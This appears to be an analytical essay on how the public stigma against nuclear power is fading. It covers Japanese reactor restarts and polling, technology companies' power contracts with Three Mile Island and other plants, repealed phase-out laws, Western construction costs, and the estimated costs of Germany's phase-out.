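Of the possible causes, fuel costs best match the timing of the rise in public support for restarts. Japan replaced its idle reactors largely with imported gas, coal and oil, and electricity became more expensive. Economists later linked the higher prices to extra deaths in cold weather. Even so, support changed little for eight years. Then fuel prices soared, Russia invaded Ukraine and, in March 2022, the authorities warned Tokyo of power shortages. In the Asahi's February 2023 poll, 81 percent said rising energy costs had become a greater burden in their daily lives.

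Restarts save fuel, but their effect on household bills is less certain. The U.S. Energy Information Administration reports that Japan's gas-fired generation has fallen every year since 2017 as reactors returned. TEPCO's customers pay at least 10 percent more than those of Kansai Electric and Kyushu Electric, which have restarted more reactors, and the government's supporters often cite this difference. Some of it may have other causes, such as TEPCO's Fukushima costs. TEPCO had already set its prices on the assumption that Units 6 and 7 would run, so starting Unit 6 did not immediately lower bills. Hokkaido Electric has offered households an 11 percent price cut if Tomari restarts.

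Government policy probably had less influence on the turn in public opinion. Governments had wanted restarts since at least 2014, when the cabinet called nuclear power an important source of steady electricity, but the public remained opposed. The more ambitious policies, such as longer operating lives and new reactors, came in 2023, after the polls had moved, so politicians may have followed the voters. Before the election of February 2026, Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026) reported that many parties were re-evaluating nuclear power. A month later, as war with Iran raised energy bills, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party for the People called for "full use" of nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The Asahi's latest poll came just before the war, so it can't show whether the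 public agreed with him.

A third explanation is that Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had answered to the industry's promoters and was discredited by the accident. The new body's stricter rules could have given people a reason to believe that reactors were safer. This is the most hopeful account of how a stigma ends, because it would mean that people responded to a real improvement.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that the Authority won people over. If it had, public support should have risen after 2013, when it issued its standards, or after 2015, when the first reactors met them and ran without a serious accident. But support was still about 30 percent in 2021.

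Roughly half the people in an online survey had heard of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, down from 70 or 80 percent soon after its founding. The Authority commissioned the survey of 7,100 people aged 20 to 69 and published the results in its 2026 report on its public relations. As a source of information, 38 percent trusted the Authority, 15 percent distrusted it and 47 percent said neither. About 50 percent of those who had heard of it trusted it, compared with 22 percent of those who hadn't. The Authority interprets this gap as evidence that better publicity would raise trust, but people who already trust officials may be more likely to remember the Authority's name.

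The report also describes discussion groups with 30 people, in which both supporters and opponents of restarts felt that nobody had properly explained why the Authority judged a reactor safe. The Authority's online videos, mostly recordings of meetings, rarely attract more than 2,000 views.

A reformed regulator may still have been necessary. Governors would have found it much harder to approve a restart based on the old agency's assurances, and voters who want reactors back "if safety can be ensured" need a regulator that can ensure it. By barring Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from operating for two years, the Authority also showed that it would stop a powerful company. The new regulator had existed for about nine years before high energy prices gave most people a reason to rely on it.

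Memories of the accident are fading as well, and the Authority's survey found declining interest in it. That could explain why opponents have drifted towards having no opinion, but not a sudden rise in 2022, because people forget gradually.

### Payments and opinion in Niigata

When Niigata's residents were asked about the restart, 50 percent were positive and 47 percent negative, according to Adnkronos' *Niigata Governor Tolerates Restart of TEPCO N-Power Plant* (2025). CNIC reports that 37 percent agreed when the prefecture asked whether the conditions for restarting were currently in place. A resident might well favour a restart in principle but think that the evacuation roads are too narrow. News agencies misread the 37 percent as support for the restart and reported that 60 percent opposed it, a claim repeated in The Star's *Japan restarts world's biggest nuclear plant once again after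 hiccup* (2026).

Opposition to restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant is lowest among the people who live closest to it. Adnkronos' *Many Locals Oppose Kashiwazaki-Kariwa N-Plant Restart* (2025) put opposition at 33 percent in the village of Kariwa and 40 percent in the city of Kashiwazaki, which share the site. In the nearby cities of Nagaoka, Ojiya, Tokamachi and Tsubame, opponents outnumbered supporters. Kariwa was the only place where most people thought the conditions for a restart had been met. Americans who live beside reactors are also unusually favourable to them. In both countries the neighbours are used to the plant, and many work there. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa employs about 6,700 people.

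Money could also explain the pattern. Until 2025, only municipalities within 10 kilometres of a plant qualified for certain state aid, although an accident could force people much farther away to leave. The electricity goes to the Tokyo region. Nagaoka therefore bore some of the risk and received little in exchange, so its reluctance made sense even if its residents did not particularly fear radiation.

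The government extended the aid to 30 kilometres from the plant in August 2025 and promised in October to pay the full cost of evacuation routes. TEPCO offered about 100 billion yen over ten years for jobs, safety and new businesses, and said it would consider dismantling the ageing Units 1 and 2. TEPCO's offer works out to less than 5,000 yen (about 30 dollars) a year for each of Niigata's roughly 2.1 million people.

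These offers had no visible effect on residents. The Japan Times (2025) reports that in a survey the prefecture ran from late October to early November, 61 percent of people within 30 kilometres of the plant still said the conditions for a restart were not in place. The governor approved the restart later in November. He welcomed TEPCO's contribution, and the payments may have made it easier for him to approve the restart in a divided prefecture.

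### What still feeds distrust

Nearly 70 percent of Niigata's residents were worried about TEPCO running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, according to DW. TEPCO also ran Fukushima Daiichi, where reactors melted down in 2011, and ten years later it failed to keep unauthorised people out of a control room.

In January 2026 another utility, Chubu Electric Power, gave people a fresh reason for suspicion when it disclosed that it might have underestimated the earthquake shaking its Hamaoka plant could face. The Authority treated this as misconduct in calculating the figure that a plant's earthquake protection is based on, and halted the review. In July it said the company had tried to hide evidence after the investigation began. Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations on 14 September. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reports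 that later that month, after outside lawyers had finished their inquiry, the company filed papers withdrawing its applications to restart two reactors.

The scandal can reasonably be taken as proof that the new system works, since a company that cheated lost its restart and its leaders. It is also reasonable to doubt the system, because the Authority relies on calculations the owners supply, and nobody can be sure other owners were honest. The five most watched videos the Authority posted in the year to January 2026 were all about Hamaoka, though the most popular had only 4,740 views.

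A reactor with a full cooling pool has nowhere to put its spent fuel, so it would eventually have to stop even if the public supported it. Yamaguchi (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the pools at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and two other plants will be full within five years, and that Japan has no permanent store for the waste. The government is considering Minamitorishima, a remote Pacific island, as a site. Inagaki told her that without solid plans for the fuel, "our power generation will stall sooner or later."

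### Stigma removed or outweighed

If the stigma had disappeared, Japanese people would judge a reactor much as they judge a gas plant, by its cost, usefulness and measured risks. If expensive energy had only outweighed the stigma, they would still find reactors tainted but tolerate them for the time being. The sudden rise in support in 2022 seems to fit the second explanation. So does the Asahi's poll of February 2023, in which 51 percent wanted idle reactors restarted but only 45 percent wanted new ones built, with 46 percent against. The 6-point gap is weak evidence, though, because building a reactor costs far more than restarting one, so even someone who feared neither could support restarts and oppose new reactors.

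Energy prices explain the later change in opinion less well. Opposition kept falling even after import prices dropped far below their 2022 peak, though it should have recovered if people had accepted nuclear power reluctantly because energy was expensive. Household bills stayed higher than before the crisis, which may have kept up the pressure to accept it, but the growing number of people with no opinion suggests that many who once feared nuclear power are now indifferent to it.

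National opinion on restarts held steady in early 2026 despite trouble at two plants. The Hamaoka scandal became public in January, and two weeks later the first TEPCO reactor to restart since the accident stopped within days. In mid-February an Asahi poll found 51 percent for restarts and 35 percent against, almost exactly as in 2024, which suggests that people no longer held a failure at one plant against all the others. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* claims that the Hamaoka scandal rekindled public anxiety. It may have done so later in the year, when the cover-up emerged.

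Other concerns seem to have outweighed the national stigma against nuclear power before the stigma itself weakened, and the public does not seem to have become enthusiastic since. A second serious accident could quickly bring the stigma back, because so many people have no settled view.

Much of the remaining opposition in Niigata comes from people who distrust TEPCO, for reasons on the public record, and want better roads before they live beside its reactor. This is not stigma in the sense of avoidance that goes beyond the evidence. If TEPCO is the problem, several uneventful years at Unit 6 or a different owner could win these opponents over, but neither would satisfy people who object to nuclear power itself.

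## Technology companies as buyers of nuclear power

Japan's idle reactors could restart only once regulators and governors agreed, while the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lacked a customer. Its owner shut it down in 2019, saying it was losing money and that state lawmakers had refused to subsidise it, according to KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years for its data centres. Google, Amazon and Meta have made deals of their own. Constellation, the reactor's current owner, calls the planned restart a turning point for the American nuclear industry in its press release *One Year Later* (2025).

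### Why a data centre wants a reactor

Data centres use a lot of electricity at all hours, but solar panels produce nothing at night and wind power varies with the weather. The Three Mile Island reactor ran at maximum capacity 96.3 percent of the time in its last year of operation, according to Constellation (2024). Gas plants can also run all night, but they emit carbon dioxide, and the large technology companies have promised to cut their emissions. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Hefty Price for Three Mile Island Clean Power* (2024) reports that utilities were already building more gas plants to meet the new demand, which made those promises harder to keep.

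The reactor's electricity will go into the grid that PJM operates across the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, not directly to Microsoft. Microsoft will count it against what its data centres there use. Because those data centres draw from the grid, they will keep running when the reactor stops to refuel. Microsoft therefore gets a claim to carbon-free electricity, a predictable price, and a larger supply in a region where it needs more power.

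### How a contract pays for a restart

A plant without a long contract sells its electricity at the wholesale price. That is financially risky for a reactor, because its staff and maintenance cost about the same whether that price is high or low. Anyone who lent money to restart a reactor would be betting on electricity prices for decades.

A power purchase agreement removes most of that risk. The buyer promises to take the plant's electricity for many years on agreed terms, so the owner can predict its income and borrow against it. The lender still has to trust that the reactor will run and the buyer will be able to pay, but few companies are more creditworthy than Microsoft or Google. NextEra Energy (2025), which owns the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, says that its 25-year contract with Google "enables the investment" in restarting it.

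Constellation and Microsoft have not published their price, but analysts' estimates of it allow a rough calculation of the deal's size. At 96.3 percent of full output, the 835-megawatt reactor would produce about 7.04 million megawatt-hours a year.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft would pay about $112 per megawatt-hour, which comes to about $789 million a year. According to Utility Dive, analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated $98, against a market price of around $50. At $98, Microsoft would pay $690 million a year. Depending on which bank is right, Microsoft would pay between $340 million and $440 million a year more than the market price. Within about five years, that premium alone would cover the $1.6 billion Constellation expects to spend on the restart.

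The true premium may be smaller. Microsoft is also buying the plant's capacity (its availability when the grid is short of power) and the right to claim its electricity as carbon-free, and the $50 may not include either. The market price could also rise above the contract price during the 20 years, and Microsoft would then be paying less than the market price. Even at the high estimate, the premium is small for a company that expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year.

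Jefferies also estimated that wind and solar power in the same region cost about $60 per megawatt-hour, so Microsoft agreed to pay nearly twice as much for nuclear power. Tainted goods usually sell at a discount, as Goiânia's clothing did after the caesium accident. Microsoft evidently thought steady output was worth much more than any embarrassment about buying from Three Mile Island. Constellation renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center, after a former chief executive. It may have wanted only to honor him, but perhaps it also wanted to drop the old name, since few American place names remind people more strongly of a nuclear accident.

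### Who else pays

NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, calls Duane Arnold "a perfect example of data centers paying their own way" because Iowa households bear none of the cost. That is true of their electricity bills, as far as the company has described the contract, but federal taxpayers also help finance reactor restarts. KSL reports that the Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for three restarts, including $1 billion for the Crane plant. Constellation also expects a tax credit of roughly $30 per megawatt-hour, worth about $210 million a year at the output calculated above.

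Constellation would probably have gone ahead with the Crane restart without the federal loan. It announced the restart 14 months before the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025) reported that the loan had closed, and Constellation (2025) says only that the loan lowers its financing costs. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, told the Associated Press (published by KSL) that he couldn't think of a worse use of taxpayers' money, because these are low-risk projects with plenty of demand. Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council, another research group, thought the loans were a terrific way to get electricity the country needs. In the case of the Crane plant, Spencer has the better argument, because a company with a 20-year Microsoft contract could have borrowed elsewhere, though at a higher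 rate.

But a restart doesn't need a technology company. The one furthest along, at Palisades in Michigan, has other customers and a larger federal loan.

### What the companies have signed

Some of the main deals are much firmer than others. The table lists purchases from existing and closed plants first, then plans for new kinds of reactor.

| Buyer and seller | Agreed | Megawatts | Type | Promised start | Late 2026 |
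|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Constellation (Crane) | September 2024 | 835 | Restart | 2028, later moved to 2027 | Licence requests pending |
| Google, NextEra (Duane Arnold) | October 2025 | 615, part of it for a local cooperative | Restart | Early 2029 | Not yet running |
| Amazon, Talen (Susquehanna) | June 2025 | Up to 1,920 | Existing plant | Growing until 2032 | Plant running |
| Meta, Constellation (Clinton) | June 2025 | 1,121 | Existing plant | 2027 | Plant running |
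| Meta, Vistra (three plants) | January 2026 | 2,609 | Existing plants, including 433 from upgrades | Late 2026 to 2034 | Plants running |
| Google, Kairos | October 2024 | Up to 500 | New design | 2030 | 50 megawatts under contract |
| Amazon, X-energy | October 2024 | 320 at first | New design | 2030s | Not built |
| Meta, Oklo | January 2026 | Up to 1,200 | New design | 2030 | Not built |
| Meta, TerraPower | January 2026 | Up to about 2,800 | New design | 2032 | Not built |

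The Crane restart seems to be on course. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, found in September 2026 that the restart would have no significant effect on the environment, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). But the owner still needs the Commission to approve an exemption and three changes to the licence. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it (permanently retiring it). By late 2026, none of the restarts or new reactors in the table had delivered electricity.

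Most of the firm purchases are from plants that already run. Amazon's contract with Talen and Meta's contracts for Clinton and for the existing output of two Vistra plants together cover about 5,200 megawatts. Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA* describes the Clinton deal as a way to keep the plant open for another 20 years and add 30 megawatts. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta just inked a 20-year deal* (O'Brien, 2025) says Meta would help "revive" Clinton, but the plant had never retired.

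These contracts may still prevent closures. Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) notes that only a few years ago, Davis-Besse and Perry, two Ohio plants that will supply Meta, were due to close early. Vistra now plans to apply for 20-year licence extensions for all three of its plants in the deal. However, electricity demand is growing so fast that Vistra might well have kept them open without Meta.

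The firm contracts add about 2,000 megawatts to the grid, roughly 2 percent of the capacity of America's existing reactors. The two restarts account for 1,450 megawatts, upgrades to existing plants for about 460, and a new reactor for 50.

The 50 megawatts will come from Hermes 2, a reactor that Kairos Power plans in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Corio (2025) explains in *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power* that a federal utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, will buy the electricity and Google will buy the right to count it as clean. The utility's chief executive, Don Moul, said that Google was taking on some of the cost and risk of a first-of-a-kind reactor so that his customers would not have to. This helps nuclear power, because the first reactor of any design usually costs more than later ones. But Camacho (2025) pointed out in *Google, TVA and Kairos Power launch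 advanced nuclear partnership* that the deal did not yet involve much energy. The rest of Google's 500 megawatts depends on later contracts.

Meta (2026) said in January that its three new agreements would unlock up to 6.6 gigawatts (6,600 megawatts) of nuclear power, but the only firm addition is 433 megawatts of upgrades, less than 7 percent of the total. A third of the total comes from reactors that are already running, and about 60 percent would come from reactors that have not been built.

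The unbuilt part consists mostly of options. According to Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026), Meta will support early work on two TerraPower reactors and hold rights to the energy from up to six more. The companies had not chosen a site for any of the eight when they signed. Oklo plans as many as 16 reactors of 75 megawatts each in Ohio. In 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused it a licence for a 1.5-megawatt version, and Oklo has changed the planned size several times since.

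In November 2026 the Commission approved construction of four reactors using the X-energy design that Amazon is backing. These four are for a Dow chemical plant in Texas, and X-energy's customer will need a separate licence to run them (Kovaleski, *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*). The approval was the third permit for an advanced reactor that year, so the new designs are moving forward, but Amazon's own reactors are further behind.

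If the companies lose interest in AI or find cheaper electricity, they can let their options on new reactors lapse at little cost. Microsoft couldn't withdraw from its Crane agreement so easily. The companies' demand for existing reactors is therefore much more secure than their demand for new ones.

### Whether they reversed the stigma

Technology companies can't have started the recovery in American opinion, because it began around 2020. In Pew Research Center polls, support for building more nuclear plants had risen 13 points by 2024, before Microsoft signed its contract, and it rose only 3 more by 2025.

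The technology companies' contracts could have contributed to the later rise in support for nuclear power. Gallup's report on its 2025 poll noted that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had joined large financial institutions in pledging to greatly increase nuclear power. But Gallup did not ask its question in 2024, so its polls can't show whether the rise since 2023 came before or after the contracts. The rise came from Republicans and independents, and support among Democrats did not change. If people had been following companies that promised to cut their emissions, support among Democrats should have risen too. Donald Trump's return to office fits this partisan pattern better.

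Later polls show no clear effect either. In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), 58 percent of 1,133 Americans supported nuclear power, the same as in 2025, though Google had announced the Duane Arnold restart and Meta had signed four contracts in the year or so before. Most Americans probably never heard of these deals. Many people in Pennsylvania must have heard of the plan to restart Three Mile Island, but they already favoured it by more than two to one in a statewide poll that Constellation cited on the day it announced its contract with Microsoft.

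The deals seem to have mattered more to investors. Constellation's shares jumped about 22 percent on the day of the announcement, and Morgan Stanley analysts became more optimistic about two other companies that own reactors. The National Academies warned that nuclear power's reputation for controversy can spread through financial markets, and here a good reputation spread the same way. Latitude Media's *Meta strikes 6.6 GW nuclear deal to fuel its AI supercluster* notes that energy analysts called nuclear power a dying industry as recently as 2021. But investors responded to the price as well as the famous customer. NextEra's shares fell nearly 3 percent when it discussed its deal with Google, according to S&P Global (2025).

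The contracts also gave politicians something to support. On the day of the Microsoft announcement, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, urged PJM to speed up its review of plants that were ready to connect to the grid. Constellation had expected that review to last until early 2028. PJM then agreed to a faster review, and in 2026 federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from another plant, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. The restart date moved up to 2027. The faster treatment favoured a project with a rich customer, but it was also sensible for a plant that had been connected to the grid for decades.

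It is harder to tell how much the technology companies' lobbying achieved, because the federal government already supported nuclear power. The Biden administration approved the Palisades loan in 2024, and the Trump administration kept paying it out. The companies provided a new argument, that nuclear power would help America lead in AI. In 2024 Microsoft's head of energy described the Crane contract as a way to help decarbonise the grid. In 2026 his counterpart at Meta also talked about clean power, but added "strengthening American leadership in energy innovation." The Republican senator Bernie Moreno and the Democratic governor Josh Shapiro both praised Meta's deal with Vistra, so the argument can appeal to both parties.

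The American companies' deals have also drawn attention in Japan, where The Japan News presented them as part of a worldwide trend when it explained the government's urgency about restarting reactors. It quoted a senior economy ministry official who feared that without nuclear power "we'll be left behind in global competition". The government already wanted restarts, and the deals gave it evidence that other countries' most successful companies wanted nuclear power too.

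### Resentment of data centres

The companies could also harm nuclear power's reputation. If people come to see reactors as serving data centres, anger at data centres may spread to reactors.

Electricity bills are the most likely source of anger. Between PJM's auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26, the price it pays power plants to be available rose about ninefold, and the market's independent monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase. A contract with a running plant does not itself take power off the grid, but a new data centre raises demand, and if its owner buys from an old reactor, almost no new supply is added to meet it. The Vistra plants in Ohio, for example, already produce enough for nearly 2 million homes and businesses, by KSL's rule of thumb. Restarting a closed reactor adds supply, which should hold prices down, but customers may not notice if their bills keep rising.

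When the owners of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant decided to close it, they projected that cheaper sources such as wind would save Iowa's customers $300 million. Now the plant is coming back because Google will pay for it. If bills in Iowa rise anyway, residents may doubt the promise that they bear no cost, even if it is true.

People near a plant may also feel that they bear the risk while a distant company gets the benefit. Residents of Nagaoka, near the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, made a similar complaint about Tokyo. The American plants offer their neighbours more in return. Constellation says the Crane plant employed more than 600 full-time workers before it closed, and NextEra promises about 400 permanent jobs at Duane Arnold.

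In ecoAmerica's 2026 survey, 70 percent of Americans said data centre operators should have to use clean energy "such as wind, solar, and nuclear", 13 percent disagreed, and the rest were unsure. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans were in favour. This suggests that data centres could give people a reason to want more nuclear power. However, someone who wanted data centres to run on solar power alone could also have said yes. Eighty-two percent of respondents thought it important for the government to protect nearby communities from pollution, even where a data centre has clean energy on its site.

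The same survey found that people worried less about nuclear safety and waste than in 2018 but more about cost, which concerned 70 percent, up 5 points. Data centres may not be the reason, since new reactors have a reputation for being expensive, but higher bills would reinforce this worry. ecoAmerica also found that 81 percent thought using nuclear energy alongside wind and solar was important for affordable electricity, so many people evidently hope that reactors will lower their bills but worry that they won't.

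So far resentment has not visibly reduced support for nuclear power. But none of these polls asked whether people would think differently of a reactor if its electricity went to a technology company, and the reactors that would make the connection obvious are not running yet. An early fault at one of them could be especially damaging to public support. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, argues that the owners of the restarting plants aren't spending enough to make them safe, and that engineers designed most American reactors for the weather of fifty years ago. One of the restarting plants, Duane Arnold, closed two months early in 2020 because a windstorm damaged it.

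## Bans lifted, reactors built, and what could not be recovered

Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, but three of its reactors closed that year, two of them after the vote. Although public opinion and parliament had both turned in favor of nuclear power, the reactors' owner, Engie, had spent years preparing to shut them and did not want to keep running them.

A country can therefore accept nuclear power and change its laws without gaining any electricity. Like the technology companies' options on unbuilt reactors, a repealed ban only makes new plants possible.

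### Repeals and pledges

The table lists six places that had turned against nuclear power and had begun to reconsider by the end of 2025.

| Place | Restriction | Steps taken by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 law to close every reactor | Parliament repealed it in May 2025 |
| Sweden | At most ten reactors, only at existing sites | Both limits ended in January 2024, and state loans for new reactors followed in 2025 |
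| Taiwan | 40-year limit on each reactor | Parliament allowed 20 more years in May 2025 |
| Italy | Referendums against nuclear power in 1987 and 2011 | The cabinet approved a bill to allow reactors again in October 2025 |
| Switzerland | Ban on new plants, approved by voters in 2017 | The government proposed lifting it in August 2025 |
| Denmark | 1985 decision to leave nuclear power out of energy planning | The government announced a study of new reactor types in May 2025 |

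None of the six was building a reactor when 2026 began. Most of these changes are recent, and a utility needs years to choose a site and a design, so the lack of construction doesn't prove much by itself. Sweden offers a longer test because it had already relaxed its law once. In 2010 its parliament ended a commitment to phase out nuclear power and let companies replace old reactors, though without subsidies. No company built one, and between 2015 and 2020 the owners closed four reactors, blaming low electricity prices and a special tax on nuclear capacity.

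On 13 May 2025, Taiwan's parliament voted to let nuclear reactors operate longer, but too late for the island's last working reactor, whose licence expired four days later. In August, about three-quarters of those who voted in a referendum supported restarting the plant, but the measure failed because fewer than a quarter of eligible voters had voted yes.

Germany shut its last three reactors on 15 April 2023. Its present chancellor regrets this, but the law has not changed. Austria wrote its rejection of nuclear power into its constitution in 1999, so reversing it would take a two-thirds vote in parliament. Spain still plans to close all its reactors. South Korea adopted a phase-out policy in 2017 but dropped it in 2022, which suggests that pro-nuclear policies could be just as short-lived.

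In June 2025 the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, also changed position and agreed to finance nuclear projects again. Its last loan for a reactor was to Italy in 1959. Its first priorities were extending the lives of existing reactors, improving grids and supporting research into small designs, so it will not finance many large plants soon. The decision could still matter a great deal later, because reactors cost so much to build that the interest rate can determine whether a country can afford one.

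At the 2023 UN climate conference, a group of countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. Thirty-three countries had signed by the November 2025 conference, and 38 by September 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026). The association calculates that governments' targets add up to 1,457 gigawatts by 2050, enough to triple capacity if every government meets its target. But no one has proposed projects for 559 gigawatts of that total, which is more than half of the new capacity, and the association considers the American and Indian targets unlikely to be met.

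### What is being built

The world's reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025. That was about 9 percent of all electricity, down from around 17 percent in the mid-1990s, because total electricity supply has grown much faster than nuclear output.

Companies began building eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China. The World Nuclear Association puts the other two in Russia. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey by analysts who are sceptical of the industry, puts one in Russia and one in South Korea, according to RenewEconomy, an Australian news site. Neither source lists any in western Europe or North America.

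bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports that China had 64 working reactors and was building another 37, with a capacity of about 42 gigawatts. That is roughly half of the 82 gigawatts under construction worldwide. Türkiye and Egypt are each building four Russian-designed reactors, and Britain is building two at Hinkley Point.

According to *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (Ihédate, 2026), companies were building reactors in 11 countries at the start of 2026, five fewer than two years earlier. Over the same period, more countries endorsed the tripling pledge. Some countries were no longer building because they had finished their reactors. The United States and France each completed one in 2024 and had not begun another large one by the end of 2025.

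The Status Report counts 404 reactors in operation, 34 fewer than at the 2002 peak. Other totals are higher, partly because they include reactors that have not run for years. According to GRS, a German reactor safety research organisation, 19 reactors in Japan and four in India are in long-term outage. The number of working reactors fell in 2025. Seven closed, and the World Nuclear Association attributes four of the closures, three in Belgium and one in Taiwan, to political decisions.

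### Why Western countries build so few reactors

The rival explanations are again fear and cost. Excessive regulation is usually blamed on fear, and lost skills are counted as a cause of high costs.

The most recent large American project mostly supports the cost explanation. Georgia Power and its partners expected to pay about $14 billion for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant but paid about $35 billion, including financing. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. Westinghouse, which designed them, let construction begin before it had finished the detailed drawings. Suppliers delivered faulty parts, crews had to redo their work, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a sister project that year. Public fear had little to do with Vogtle's delays and overruns. Georgia's regulators supported the project throughout,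 and the federal government guaranteed about $12 billion of loans.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, write that recent Chinese reactors have taken four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. Each of Vogtle's reactors cost nearly nine times that. Chinese wages are lower and state-owned builders can borrow cheaply, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in skill. China also struggled with unfamiliar designs. Its first four Westinghouse-designed reactors took about nine years, while Zhangzhou 2, one of a series built to a standard Chinese design, took five years and two months.

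The World Nuclear Association attributes the overruns at Vogtle, Flamanville and Hinkley Point to each being the first of its kind in a country without a continuous building programme. An industry body has reason to favour this explanation, since the remedy is to order more reactors. But India, which never adopted a phase-out and has built reactors more or less continuously, took 163 months to finish Rajasthan 7, so a steady programme isn't enough by itself.

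Those who blame regulation point to rules that change while a plant is being built. For example, in 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and Westinghouse had to redesign the building around its reactor after Georgia Power had already ordered two. The rule followed the attacks of September 2001, so the threat was real, but the government did not require new chemical plants or stadiums to survive the same impact. Singling out nuclear risk in this way comes close to stigma.

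Everyday regulation costs much less than these disputes suggest. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate by the American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, of around $60 million a year for the average American nuclear plant. For a single large reactor, that is less than one cent per kilowatt-hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of redesigning or delaying a plant during construction, when rules can add the most expense.

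Studies of past construction costs give each side some support. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply, especially for plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, but costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea, which suggests that rising costs are not inevitable. Nordhaus campaigns for nuclear power, and critics complained that the study left out interest payments, which can be enormous when construction is slow. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that French costs had risen even during a large, standardised programme that public opposition barely slowed.

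In a 2020 paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied why American reactors had become more expensive. They found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervising the workforce. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed. Later plants of the same design often cost more than the first, which is evidence against the idea that repetition alone makes reactors cheap.

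*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) tests the effect of opposition more directly, by comparing American states. States with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants, but not for coal plants, which many leading environmentalists preferred at the time. If expensive labour were the only cause, coal plants should have cost more in those states too. But reactors need more skilled labour, so high wages may raise their costs more. The study describes its result as suggestive, which seems right.

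Competing industries can also benefit from public fear of nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil fuel companies to votes in Congress between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, particularly on close votes, but there was no such pattern before the accident. Fossil fuel companies also gave around 40 percent more than expected in the election cycle of the accident, though that estimate is only weakly significant. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making many more anti-nuclear speeches, while those sponsored by other unions did not.

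The donations may not have influenced the votes, because a company might give more to a politician who is already turning against nuclear power for other reasons. The British evidence is harder to explain this way, because the miners had chosen whom to sponsor before the accident. But that evidence covers only speeches, and members of parliament almost never voted on reactors.

Cost explains recent Western failures better than fear does, though fear explains more of what happened in the 1970s and 1980s. The two periods are connected, because decades of rejecting nuclear power are one reason so few people still knew how to build a reactor when governments wanted one.

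### What the phase-outs cost

Closing a reactor, or never building it, also harms people if coal or gas takes its place. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) tried to count the people harmed by the closure of the ten German reactors that shut between 2011 and 2017.

The researchers used hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to train a machine-learning model to predict which plants run under which conditions. They then predicted each plant's output with and without the closures, and treated the difference as the effect of the phase-out. A simple comparison of Germany before and after the closures would also have captured the effects of its rapid growth in wind and solar power and the falling price of coal. They found that coal plants and imports had supplied most of the missing electricity.

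According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, the study then estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths from pollution and 36 million additional tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It valued each death at $7.9 million and each tonne at $50, which gives $8.7 billion for the deaths and $1.8 billion for the carbon. Higher operating costs brought the total to about $12 billion a year.

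The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Many victims of air pollution are old or already ill, so counting lost years of life instead of deaths would probably give a much smaller sum. The journal version, published under the same title (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even the top of that range is about a quarter below the first estimate at 2017 exchange rates.

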